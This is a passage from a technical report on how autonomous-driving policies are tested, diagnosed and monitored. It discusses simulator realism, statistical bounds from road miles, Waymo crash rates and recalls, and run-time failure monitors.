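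A description of a failure can match the experts' descriptions and still be wrong. In one published example from a rainy scene, the experts and GPT-4o all named the slippery road as one cause of the collision. But the study defined a failure as a planned path that comes too close to another object in recorded traffic. No car drove that path, so poor tyre grip could not have caused the failure. The description is plausible because rain causes such accidents in ordinary driving.

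After retraining, the planner's collision rate on the validation set was 0.19% with videos chosen using the descriptions, compared with 0.31% with extra videos that did not target the failures. The descriptions must therefore contain useful information about where the planner fails, though perhaps only the kind of scene and not the cause. For example, training on more videos of rainy streets might help a planner that fails there, whatever the cause.

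Ma and colleagues also followed individual failures of the planner UniAD through three rounds of retraining. The total fell from 22 to 14, and four of the final 14 were new. Ten of the 16 failures left after the second round remained after the third. Ma and colleagues report that the system corrected 62.5% of failures, but by their counts that is the share the third round did not correct.

A developer could test whether the categories predict new failures by labelling unseen scenes before running the planner, then checking whether it fails more often in those labelled as risky. The three categories of foreground, background and weather are too broad to predict much, because almost every scene has something notable in at least one of them.

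### Reading concepts inside the network

The descriptions in CorrectAD come from outside the planner. *SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the planner's activations, the numbers the network calculates internally while processing an image. Developers can also use activations for warnings while the vehicle drives, but *SPHINX* uses them to explain a failure afterwards.

An existing method called CRAFT identifies recurring patterns in the activations, called concepts, and matches each one to the parts of the images where it appears. One concept might correspond to lane markings and another to oncoming cars. For every frame, CRAFT maps the image regions where the most important concepts appear. The researchers add three more measurements: how much of the map lies outside the regions relevant to driving, how much the commands vary when the network runs repeatedly on the same frame,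 and how abruptly the commands change between frames.

A vision-language model receives the frames where these signs of trouble are strongest and writes a diagnosis. In one case, an oncoming car was on the wrong side of the road. The policy kept the throttle open and steered almost straight ahead, then braked fully only in the last of the five frames shown. The vision-language model described the policy as hesitant and its attention as spread over the road and buildings. A language model then wrote new scenarios that require an early reaction to such a car, and the researchers retrained the policy on them.

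The test of the maps used a sequence of 13 frames in which the policy steered through a turn. Covering the regions that the concepts highlighted clearly changed the steering in the early frames, while covering the same number of randomly placed patches hardly changed it. This intervention shows that the policy used those regions, but not that the map explains a crash. The highlighted regions included the direction of the lane, and hiding the lane would alter the steering of almost any policy. The sequence also covered only one turn and included no failure.

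Across five kinds of dangerous scene, retraining raised four policies' average completion rates from between 22% and 37% to between 86% and 93%. Two methods that generate scenes without using the policy's internals reached between 42% and 70%. However, the test set pooled scenes from all three methods, including the researchers' own. Their system also differs from the other two in more than the concept maps. Repeating the retraining with maps from the wrong frames would show how much the maps contribute. If the gains stayed the same, the concepts would only redescribe failures that the other measurements had already found.

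### Policy graphs

A policy graph summarises observed driving as a network of situations and actions, without access to the policy's activations. *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (Montese, Gimenez-Abalos et al., 2025) builds one from 830 drives of about 20 seconds each in the nuScenes dataset. It describes each moment by eleven properties, including speed in four levels, position in the lane, and whether a pedestrian, crosswalk or traffic light is ahead. Each combination that occurs becomes a node. Arrows lead from one node to the next, labelled with the action taken, such as braking or turning left, and how often it happened.

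The researchers then wrote goals, which they call desires, by hand. The goal of letting a pedestrian cross applies when the car is moving and has a crosswalk and a pedestrian ahead, and the car fulfils it by braking or stopping. Other goals describe bad driving, such as accelerating towards a pedestrian. For every situation, the graph gives the probability that the car will go on to fulfil a goal, which is the sum of the probabilities of all the paths that lead there. If a car approaching a junction meets a pedestrian at a crosswalk 60% of the time and then brakes in 80% of those cases, these paths add 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to the sum.

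*Policy Graphs and Theory of Mind for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (Montese, 2024) scores policy graphs by the probability they assign to recorded driving, and compares rain with clear weather and day with night. Unlike a written diagnosis, this probability is easy to check against new drives. If a graph built from daytime drives predicts night driving poorly, the driver or policy behaves differently at night. The graphs were built from nuScenes, a dataset of human driving, so they describe people rather than a learned policy, but the method would work the same way on a policy's own runs.

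A graph's predictions are limited by the properties it records and the drives used to build it. The eleven properties allow 122,880 combinations, more than three times the roughly 33,200 frames in the 830 drives. Many combinations are impossible, but a rare and dangerous one may well be missing or rest on a single frame. The nuScenes map also doesn't record the colour of traffic lights, so the researchers treated every light as red. The graph records only whether an object is ahead, so it would not have distinguished the vending machine that TFv6 did not pass from the mailbox that it did.

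Within those limits, a graph can predict how often a policy will brake in a familiar situation, but not why it brakes. If a car usually slows down when there is a pedestrian at a crosswalk, the cause could be the pedestrian, the crosswalk or slow traffic nearby. A graph built from observations alone can't separate causes from correlations, which is the same weakness as in the network that learned to brake from the dashboard light. A tester could use the graph to find situations where braking is common, then remove the pedestrian from images of those situations and see whether the policy still brakes.

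## Do the test results hold on public roads?

Nearly all the failures described so far happened in a simulator or in plans calculated from recorded images. A developer who wants to act on them needs to know whether the same policy would fail in the same conditions on a public road. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving, called the reality gap. If the simulator is easier than the road, testers miss failures and gain false confidence, while a harder simulator leads them to spend time on faults that don't occur on the road.

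### What can differ

The most visible difference is in the sensor input. In *Cam2Sim* (2026), a driving system never completed a test scenario in an ordinary simulator. When the camera images came from Gaussian splatting, a technique that rebuilds a recorded place from many small, soft-edged patches of colour, the system completed every run and its path was closer to the one it drove in reality. The results are preliminary, but a tester with only the ordinary simulator would probably have reported a false alarm.

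The vehicle itself may also move differently. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compares a real car with its simulation in manoeuvres such as the J-turn, in which a reversing car spins round to face forwards. The real car reached 5.6 metres per second and the simulated one 12.8. On a curve with a radius of 5 metres, a car turns at 64 degrees per second at the lower speed and 147 at the higher, so the turning rates would differ even if the simulator were perfect. The researchers could compare the shapes of the paths directly, but they had to divide the turning rates by speed before comparing them.

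Other road users are harder to simulate because they respond to the ego vehicle. If simulated traffic always gives way, a policy that merges into small gaps will do well in tests but badly on public roads where drivers close the gap. Of the studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, 50 deal with the realism of surrounding traffic and 56 with camera perception.

The mix of conditions on the road can differ from the mix in testing too, which changes the overall failure rate even if the rate measured for each condition is right. The same name may also describe different conditions in the two places. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) argues that testers should check the drop size and speed of simulated rain, how it is spread over the area, and whether it affects perception as real rain does, as well as its nominal intensity. A policy that starts to fail at 20 millimetres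 per hour in simulated rain may start to fail at a different intensity in real rain.

### Measuring agreement

Researchers can compare the sensor data, the path or the outcome between tests and public roads. Similar images are weak evidence of similar driving, because a policy may react to a difference that a person would overlook.

The Fréchet distance is a common measure of how far apart two paths are. If a person walks along one path and a dog along the other, each free to change speed but not to turn back, the Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that would let both finish. It depends on the worst mismatch between the paths, unlike an average distance.

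The automated-truck company Waabi recreates real drives in its simulator and measures how far the truck's simulated path differs from its real one, according to Tech Brew (2025). Waabi claims an average realism score of 99.7%. A simulator can score well on average and still not reproduce rare failures. For example, if a truck fails in 10 of 1,000 real scenarios but in none of their simulated copies, the simulated result is correct 99% of the time but every failure is missed.

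*SimFusion* (2026) avoids this by counting four outcomes: both tests pass, both fail, only the first fails, or only the second fails. The researchers chose 592 scenarios with a balanced mix of passes and failures and ran them in a simple simulator and a more detailed one. Two simulators can share an error, so their agreement does not establish that either matches the road. But the same count would work for a simulator and a real vehicle. It would give the share of real failures that the simulator predicted and the share of simulated failures that also happened in reality.

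Such evidence is often incomplete. Of the 235 studies in the review, 222 report some kind of validation or measurement, but only 61 report metrics from more than one of four groups: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. A study that shows only that its images look more realistic does not show whether the vehicle would pass or fail the same tests.

### The same obstacles in simulation and reality

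In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) drove a small model car with a camera and a depth sensor around an indoor track, and ran matching scenarios in a simulator with copies of the car, the track and the obstacles.

They also tested two arrangements in between. In the first, the real car moved around the room, but its driving system received only simulated sensor data. In the second, called mixed reality, the system received real sensor data with simulated obstacles added.

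The researchers tested two driving systems. One was an end-to-end network trained on nearly 180,000 real camera images. The other was a modular system that located obstacles with the depth sensor and planned a path around them. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

| System and situation | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality | Reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
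| Both systems, obstacles on straights | 0 of 5 each | 0 of 5 each | 0 of 5 each | 0 of 5 each |
| End-to-end, obstacle on a bend | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, obstacle on a bend | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, new room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The simulator made the end-to-end system look worse than it was on the bend and better than it was in the new room, so a developer could not have corrected the results by assuming that the simulator was always too easy or always too hard. The easy scenario would not have revealed a problem either, because every run passed in all four arrangements.

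The researchers gave the modular system's planner the true positions of the obstacles, and the system then passed all eight runs on the bend in both simulation and reality, so its earlier failures came from perception. The simulated car's movements were also inaccurate. With the same throttle it travelled 30% too far, and its left turns had a radius 45% too small. But using a real car with simulated sensors still gave the wrong result for the end-to-end system on the bend, while mixed reality matched the failure count in every scenario.

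The tests included few runs. The modular system failed in four of its eight real runs and none of its eight simulated ones. If its failure rate were the same in both settings, all four failures would fall in the real runs about 4% of the time. The tests also used a model car at walking pace or less, with no traffic or weather. They show that a simulator can be wrong in both directions, but not how often this happens with full-size vehicles.

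### Correcting many simulations with a few road tests

A simulator with a known error can still be useful. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, combine a small number of road tests with many simulations. For each of n road tests they record the real result F and the simulated result G for the same scenario. They also run k further scenarios in simulation only. The estimate of average performance on the road is

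average F + β × (average G in the k extra scenarios − average G in the n paired ones)

where β is a coefficient that they choose to make the estimate as precise as possible.

Suppose a vehicle's smallest time to collision averages 3.0 seconds in 100 road tests and 3.4 seconds in simulated copies of those tests. In 10,000 other simulations it averages 3.5 seconds, which suggests that the 100 road tests were slightly harder than usual. If β is 0.9, the estimated road average is 3.0 + 0.9 × (3.5 − 3.4) = 3.09 seconds. The simulator's constant error of 0.4 seconds cancels out because it affects both simulated averages.

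If ρ is the correlation between the real and simulated results, the variance of the estimate falls to

1 − ρ² × k / (k + n)

of what the road tests alone would give. With a correlation of 0.9 and many extra simulations, this is about 0.19, so roughly a fifth of the road tests are enough. In experiments on automated driving and on a four-legged robot, Luo and colleagues report that the method markedly reduced the number of real-world samples they needed.

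The method estimates an average over the scenarios it samples. Even when the overall correlation is strong, the simulator can be badly wrong in a condition that was never tested on the road, such as standing water. Luo and colleagues say that developers must test extreme outcomes and known failures separately.

### How many miles are enough?

Developers can also measure safety directly by driving on public roads and counting failures. Suppose a vehicle has a probability p of failing in each mile, independently of the others. The probability of driving n miles without a failure is

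(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If a vehicle fails at a rate of p per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a failure is 5% when pn is 3.0. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, the vehicle would have had a more than 95% chance of failing at least once. So after n miles without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) miles, or 275 million, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A fleet as safe as human drivers would have a 5% chance of doing so, and one twice as safe would have a 22% chance. If one death occurs, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles.

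The same proof for a condition that makes up 1% of driving takes 275 million miles in that condition, or 27.5 billion miles in total. If people die three times as often in that condition, the proof takes a third of the distance, which is still over 9 billion miles in total. Proof takes less driving for more common outcomes. Where human drivers have 0.21 crashes with serious injuries per million miles, a fleet needs to drive about 14 million miles without one. For the 1% condition, that takes 1.4 billion miles in total.

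### Waymo's crash rates

Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo publishes a comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. They had three crashes with a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the 58 or so expected at the human rate. With a count of only three, the 95% interval for the expected number of such crashes runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction probably lies between 85% and 99%.

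The difference varies widely by type of crash. The intervals in the table are calculated from the published counts using the exact Poisson method, which Waymo uses for its crash rates. They don't include uncertainty in the human benchmark.

| Crash with a reported injury | Expected at human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At an intersection, between vehicles | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
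| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90–100% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% | 69–91% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Secondary, after an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% | 37–73% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, but only a sixth of those expected of human drivers. The counts include crashes regardless of fault, so they do not show how often the robotaxi was the vehicle in front. Waymo had 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, compared with 13 expected from the benchmark. The interval runs from about 68% fewer to 31% more, so the data do not establish a difference.

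| Area | Million miles | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo / human | Serious crashes per million miles, Waymo / human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 / 1.95 | 0.01 / 0.10 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 / 6.71 | 0.02 / 0.39 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 / 2.49 | 0.00 / 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 / 3.25 | 0.00 / 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 / 6.44 | 0.00 / 0.22 |

Waymo's cars have 90% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark in San Francisco and 65% fewer in Los Angeles. The reductions differ mainly because the human benchmark is much higher in San Francisco, so a reduction measured in one city is a poor forecast for another.

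Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes than human drivers in Atlanta, where it had none in 8.6 million miles. By the rule of three, the upper bound on its serious-crash rate there is 0.35 per million miles. That is above the human rate of 0.22, so the result is almost no evidence that Waymo has a lower rate than human drivers. Waymo also had no serious crashes in Los Angeles, over 67 million miles. The upper bound there is 0.04, well below the human rate of 0.15, which is strong evidence of a lower rate.

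Waymo's own researchers carried out the analysis. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier version, published in a peer-reviewed journal and covering 56.7 million miles. The Waymo crash data come from reports that the company must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The human benchmark comes from police records in the same counties, excludes freeways and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most.

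Waymo also assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. The benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, so it represents ordinary traffic rather than a careful driver in a modern vehicle. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo, covering 25 million miles, found that Waymo's vehicles had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than all human-driven vehicles and 90% fewer than recent models. The age of the cars therefore seems to explain little of the difference.

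Independent criticism has been less detailed than Waymo's analysis. Writing about an earlier release that covered 170 million miles, Hawkins, a journalist at The Verge, reported that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. Waymo publishes its list of crashes and its mileage by location, so outsiders can recalculate the rates. But the files do not divide the miles by weather or light, so nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate for rain or low sun. Waymo says it cannot yet test for a difference in fatal crashes and has not adjusted the benchmark for the time of day.

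### A flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle in San Antonio slowed down at a flooded stretch of road, then drove in. Nobody was hurt, according to The Next Web (2026). The speed limit there was 40 mph, as Fox Business reports in *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*.

According to the recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the vehicle "may slow but not stop" on faster roads after detecting a flooded lane that it may be unable to cross. As with DiffusionDrive's collisions with vehicles it had detected, better detection alone would not have prevented this failure. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and NHTSA's acknowledgement (NHTSA, 2026) lists both generations of Waymo's driving system then in use.

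The incident would not have changed Waymo's published crash rates, because it injured nobody and San Antonio is not among the five areas in the data. Even a serious weakness on flooded roads could fail to show up in such an average. If flooded fast roads made up one mile in ten million, a fleet would drive only about 27 miles on them in 271 million miles.

On the day of the incident, Waymo tightened its weather limits and changed its maps, which in effect narrowed the ODD. This can immediately reduce how often vehicles encounter floods, but it does not make a vehicle that encounters one less likely to fail. In May the company was still working on a permanent fix.

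The crash comparison also omits freeways. In July 2026, Waymo filed a recall because its vehicles could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes: the system failed to recognise the zone, or it wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards.

### School buses before and after the fix

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing red lights and has its stop arm out. Waymo's vehicles often stopped but then set off too early. Waymo filed a recall on 10 December 2025 and described the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The system had features to keep it from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. While waiting, it could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on. The vehicle would have passed a test that ended as soon as it stopped.

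*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports 12 citations in less than two months. Waymo said no collisions had resulted, so these violations were also missing from the crash rates. The company finished updating all affected vehicles on 17 November, before it filed the recall.

By late January 2026, the school district in Austin had documented 23 violations, some of them after the recall, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). The district asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when children travel by bus.

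One violation after the update had a different cause. On 12 January, a Waymo vehicle in Austin stopped for a bus and prompted a remote assistant to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the vehicle drove past. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) attributes this account to preliminary findings by the National Transportation Safety Board, which also found that five other vehicles passed the same bus. A software fix that makes the vehicle wait until the signals are withdrawn would not help if a remote assistant wrongly reports that no signals are active.

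On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to examine whether Waymo's software fix was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The query is not a finding that the fix failed, and the public version of the filing omits the total number of incidents, as Bot Mutiny notes in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

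Most of the incidents came after the fix, so the fix did not end the violations. To tell whether it made the vehicles safer, we would also need to know how many buses they met before and after it. If they met twice as many afterwards, a fix that cut the violation rate per bus by 40% would still leave 55% of the incidents in the later period.

Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The lack of citations is encouraging, but some violations may go uncited because someone must record them and the police must act. The period also includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

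A count of encounters would be better evidence than either figure. In January, Waymo's chief safety officer said its vehicles encountered thousands of school buses a week. At 3,000 a week, ten weeks without a violation would show with 95% confidence that the violation rate was below one in 10,000 encounters. Counting encounters instead of miles makes the rule of three practical for some conditions that are rare per mile.

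### What evidence survives a software update?

The school-bus recall covers Waymo's software from the release of 20 August 2025 until the release of 5 November, which implies that the defect began with the August release. If so, the millions of miles Waymo had driven before then were no evidence that the new version would wait for a school bus.

Waymo pools all its software versions in its crash rates, arguing that researchers often do this with safety technology and that recent miles make up a growing share of the total. Pooling is reasonable for measuring what the service has done so far, but the average may not describe the version now on the road. In an example on its website, Waymo gives 34 crashes with an airbag deployment in 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. By 271.3 million miles the total was about 80, so the later miles had a rate of about 0.23 per million. The vehicles may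 have improved, but changes in where they drove could also explain some of the difference.

Evidence about one release accumulates slowly. A version that ran for ten weeks at four million miles a week would cover 40 million miles. If it had no serious crashes, the upper bound on its serious crash rate would be 0.075 per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.21. For a condition that makes up 1% of driving, the bound would be 7.5 per million miles, about 36 times the human rate.

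Some of the evidence still applies after an update. How often the fleet encounters flooded roads or stopped school buses depends on the world and on where the fleet drives, so earlier measurements of exposure remain useful if the routes stay the same. The human benchmark also remains valid. But failure boundaries and conditional failure rates apply only to the version the testers measured, as the retrained warehouse robot showed.

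Results from an older version can still reduce the number of new road tests. Luo and colleagues' method can use them in place of simulation results, and their value depends on how closely the two versions' results agree. With a correlation of 0.9, they can replace about four-fifths of the new tests, but with a correlation of 0.5, only a quarter. The correlation may be high overall even if the update changed how the vehicle behaves around school buses, because it encounters them so rarely.

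Test scenarios stay useful longer than test results, because a developer can run them again on each release. A developer could use recorded encounters with school buses to test whether a new version waits until the stop arm folds in. That test would not have revealed the error of 12 January unless it also included the remote assistant.

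## Can the vehicle tell when it has entered a condition it handles badly?

A developer who knows that a policy drives badly in fog can keep vehicles in the depot on foggy mornings, but fog can also form during a trip. The tighter weather limits that Waymo set after the San Antonio flood protect a vehicle already on the road only if the vehicle or its operators detect that the weather has exceeded them. A run-time monitor is meant to detect such conditions. It checks the driving system as the vehicle operates and signals when the system's behaviour may be unreliable.

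A monitor can compare the surroundings with the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD), measure how unfamiliar the input is or how uncertain the predictions are, or check the policy's internal calculations for signs of a coming failure. These signals often disagree. A vehicle in thick fog may be outside its ODD and still driving well. A carnival float is unfamiliar but usually harmless. A policy about to hit a parked car in bright sunshine may be well inside its ODD, with nothing unusual in the camera image.

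### Comparing the surroundings with the ODD

An ODD monitor needs a measurement for every limit. The vehicle can get the road type from its map and calculate the sun's angle from the time, its position and its heading. But it can recognise worn lane markings or slush only from its sensor data, and training a separate detector for each takes a lot of work. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend et al., 2026) tested whether vision-language models could recognise such conditions without special training.

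The researchers collected ten images for each of 232 conditions, including road markings, signs, weather and problems such as hard-to-read signs. When they gave GPT-4o the whole list at once, it named the right condition in 40% of the images. They then split the task into five requests, one for each group of conditions, and told the model which visual evidence to consider before answering. This raised the share to 73%. Asking for the type of road first, and then only for conditions that fit that type, lowered it to 22%, because a mistake in the first answer carried over to the second.

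With the best instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 73% of the conditions, GPT-4o 72%, Llama 4 Maverick 67% and Molmo-72B 45%. Ünal and colleagues conclude that these rates are too low for an onboard monitor, because a missed condition could let the system start driving where it should not. They recommend using such models to check routes in advance, when a person can correct the errors.

The main test could not measure false alarms, because each image had only one label even if it showed several conditions. On a second set of images, 82% of GPT-4o's detections were correct and it found 92% of the labelled objects, but these were mostly common things such as roads, buildings and standard signs. Most images in the main test were taken in daytime, so the results are weak evidence about night driving. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better.

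### Linking conditions to hazards

A check against fixed limits gives only a yes or a no. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, by Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), proposes a method that instead estimates how likely a component is to work correctly in the present conditions. The example is a car that parks itself and must not hit a pedestrian:

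1. Engineers name a hazard, such as failing to detect a person behind another object.
2. They trace the events that lead to it and draw a fault tree, a diagram of which causes are enough to produce the hazard, alone or together.
3. They attach measurable conditions to each event, such as fog, rain, lighting, the angle of the sun and the car's speed.
4. They set limits for each condition. Heavy rain, for instance, starts at 0.77 centimetres per hour, and the worst class of fog means visibility below 60 metres. A decision tree then refines the limits using simulated runs.
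5. They enter the conditions in a Bayesian network, a graph that gives the probability of each variable for every combination of the variables it depends on. The network also includes the uncertainty that comes from the object detector and its training data.

On the road, the car enters its current measurements into the network, which returns an expected performance and a variance. Suppose an object detector works correctly 99% of the time in clear air and 90% of the time in fog, and the estimated chance of fog from the measurements is 30%. The expected performance is 0.7 × 99% + 0.3 × 90% = 96.3%. A fixed limit would have to treat the fog as either present or absent.

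The estimate is only as accurate as the limits and probabilities it uses, and the paper's refined limits contradict each other. For one combination of lighting, fog and sun angle, one rule puts every speed above 43.79 km/h outside the ODD. Another puts speeds above 56.64 km/h inside the ODD when there is little rain. Under those conditions, a car travelling at 60 km/h with no rain would be both inside and outside the ODD. Engineers need to check learned limits for such errors before a vehicle relies on them.

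### Unfamiliar inputs and uncertain predictions

Some monitors need no list of conditions. SelfOracle, which Stocco, Weiss and colleagues presented in 2020, was an early example for driving networks. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and rebuilds the image from them. An autoencoder trained on ordinary driving rebuilds unfamiliar images less accurately, so a large difference between the original and the rebuilt image suggests that the vehicle has met something new. The researchers set the alarm threshold from the differences they measured in normal driving. In simulated conditions that the driving networks had not been trained for, SelfOracle predicted 77% of the failures, up to six seconds ahead.

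Another signal is disagreement among several networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Their outputs tend to be similar where the data determine the answer and to differ elsewhere. If five networks output steering angles of 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 degrees, the standard deviation is about 0.06 degrees. If they output −4, 0, 2, 5 and 7 degrees, the average is still 2 degrees, but the standard deviation is 3.8 degrees. A monitor would raise an alarm only in the second case.

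An autoencoder that flags unfamiliar scenes can raise alarms when there is no danger and miss dangers in familiar scenes. The six policies that Yang and colleagues tested hardly reacted to pedestrians in ordinary recorded street scenes, where an autoencoder would probably not raise an alarm. Measuring disagreement between networks can also miss errors that come from the training data. If five networks all learn to brake when a dashboard light comes on, as in de Haan and colleagues' example, they will all fail to react to a pedestrian, and their outputs will still agree.

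### Reading a warning from inside the policy

A monitor can also learn which internal states of a policy tend to occur shortly before a failure. Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) did this with three end-to-end policies, DriveTransformer, UniAD and VAD, in *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. While driving, each policy computes lists of numbers that represent the surrounding road users, the ego vehicle's motion and plan, and the road layout. A small added component, called a probe, uses these numbers to predict failures.

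The probe multiplies the numbers for each element, such as one nearby car, by a set of learned weights and adds them up to give a risk score ℓ. Road users, the ego vehicle and the road layout each have their own weights. The probe then combines the scores of all N elements:

g = log( (1/N) × Σ e^ℓ )

and converts g into a value between 0 and 1 with the logistic function. This way of combining the scores keeps a single dangerous element from disappearing among many harmless ones. If 99 elements score −4 and one scores 4, the plain average is −3.92, which gives a risk value of 2%. The formula gives −0.57, or 36%.

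The researchers trained the probe on the policies' own failures. They ran each policy on 220 routes in Bench2Drive, a benchmark built on CARLA, and recorded collisions, red-light and stop-sign violations, and departures from the route. They labeled every moment in the two seconds before such a failure as positive and all other moments as negative. They used 132 routes for training, 44 for choosing settings and 44 for testing. The policies' weights did not change during training, so adding the probe could not alter how they drove.

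For the main test, Liang and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that at most 5% of harmless moments triggered an alarm. They chose this threshold using the test routes themselves, which a developer could not do before deployment. They also fixed a threshold in advance and applied it to 220 new routes.

| Policy | Test routes: failures with a warning | Test routes: mean warning time | New routes: false alarms | New routes: failures with a warning | New routes: mean warning time |
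|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 49.7% | 0.70 s | 6.4% | 72.3% | 1.16 s |
| UniAD | 72.5% | 1.12 s | 5.5% | 71.9% | 1.18 s |
| VAD | 71.3% | 1.23 s | 2.7% | 69.0% | 1.07 s |

The false alarm rate is the share of harmless moments that triggered a warning. Failures without a warning count as zero in the mean warning time. Among failures on the test routes that did have a warning, the average warning time was about 1.4 to 1.7 seconds.

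The warnings still worked on new routes, but the policies, the simulator and the kinds of failure were the same. On 20 routes from another CARLA benchmark, with the threshold again fixed in advance, the probe warned of 50% to 68% of the failures. Chance could considerably shift the shares from the smaller samples. Each route contributes at most one failure to these shares, so with 44 routes a share near 50% is uncertain by at least 15 percentage points in either direction.

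Simpler monitors came close to the probe on some measures. One that tracks how much the policy's plans and commands change from moment to moment warned of 50.5% of DriveTransformer's failures, slightly more than the probe did, but gave 0.07 seconds less warning on average. The probe was clearly better at telling dangerous moments from harmless ones. Given one of each, it assigned the higher risk to the dangerous moment 83 to 87% of the time, compared with 72 to 81% for the simpler monitor.

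For DriveTransformer, much of the useful information came from the numbers that represent the ego vehicle. When the researchers retrained the probe without these numbers, the share of failures with a warning fell from 49.7% to 31.0%. With only these numbers, the share was 49.5%. The probe may therefore be recognising risky plans more than risky surroundings, which would help it warn of failures where the policy detects another vehicle and still drives into it.

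Under these labels, an alarm three seconds before a crash counts as false, although it would be more useful than one a second before. The probe is also trained only on past failures, so it may not respond to new kinds of failure. Because it reads the internal numbers of one particular network, a developer who retrains the policy has to test the probe again and probably retrain it too.

### Slowing down, handing over and stopping

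An alarm improves safety only if the vehicle or a person can do something useful in the time left. Liang and colleagues measured when alarms occurred but did not let the vehicle respond to them.

Suppose a vehicle is heading for a stationary obstacle at speed v and the alarm comes t seconds before impact. The required deceleration is then v / (2t), so a vehicle that can brake at a can stop in time if

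v ≤ 2at

A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared and gets the alarm 1.5 seconds before impact can stop in time from up to 24 metres per second (86 km/h). If the alarm goes to a driver who needs one second to react, only half a second is left when braking starts, and the maximum speed falls to 8 metres per second (29 km/h). Warnings this short are better suited to automatic braking than to handing control to a driver. Braking won't prevent every collision, though, such as one with a vehicle coming from the side.

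A vehicle has more options when conditions change slowly. As visibility drops, it can slow down until it can stop within the distance it can see. If it takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it can drive at up to 72 km/h with 50 metres of visibility and up to 54 km/h with 30 metres. A system with a driver on standby, such as BMW's, can ask the driver to take over before conditions fall outside the system's ODD.

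A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so its last resort is a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over and stopping. But this also requires the vehicle to perceive the road. If fog hides the lane markings and the vehicles behind, the policy may not find the shoulder or a safe moment to move there. A fallback triggered by a false alarm is also a hazard in dense traffic, as Ünal and colleagues point out.

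The response also has to suit the condition. For the Waymo vehicle at the flooded road in San Antonio, slowing down was not enough.

### How often is an alarm right?

Suppose a bad condition holds in 1 of every 1,000 minutes of driving. A monitor raises an alarm in 95% of the bad minutes and in 1% of the good ones. In 100,000 minutes of driving, the numbers are:

| | Bad condition | Good condition | Total |
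|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| No alarm | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

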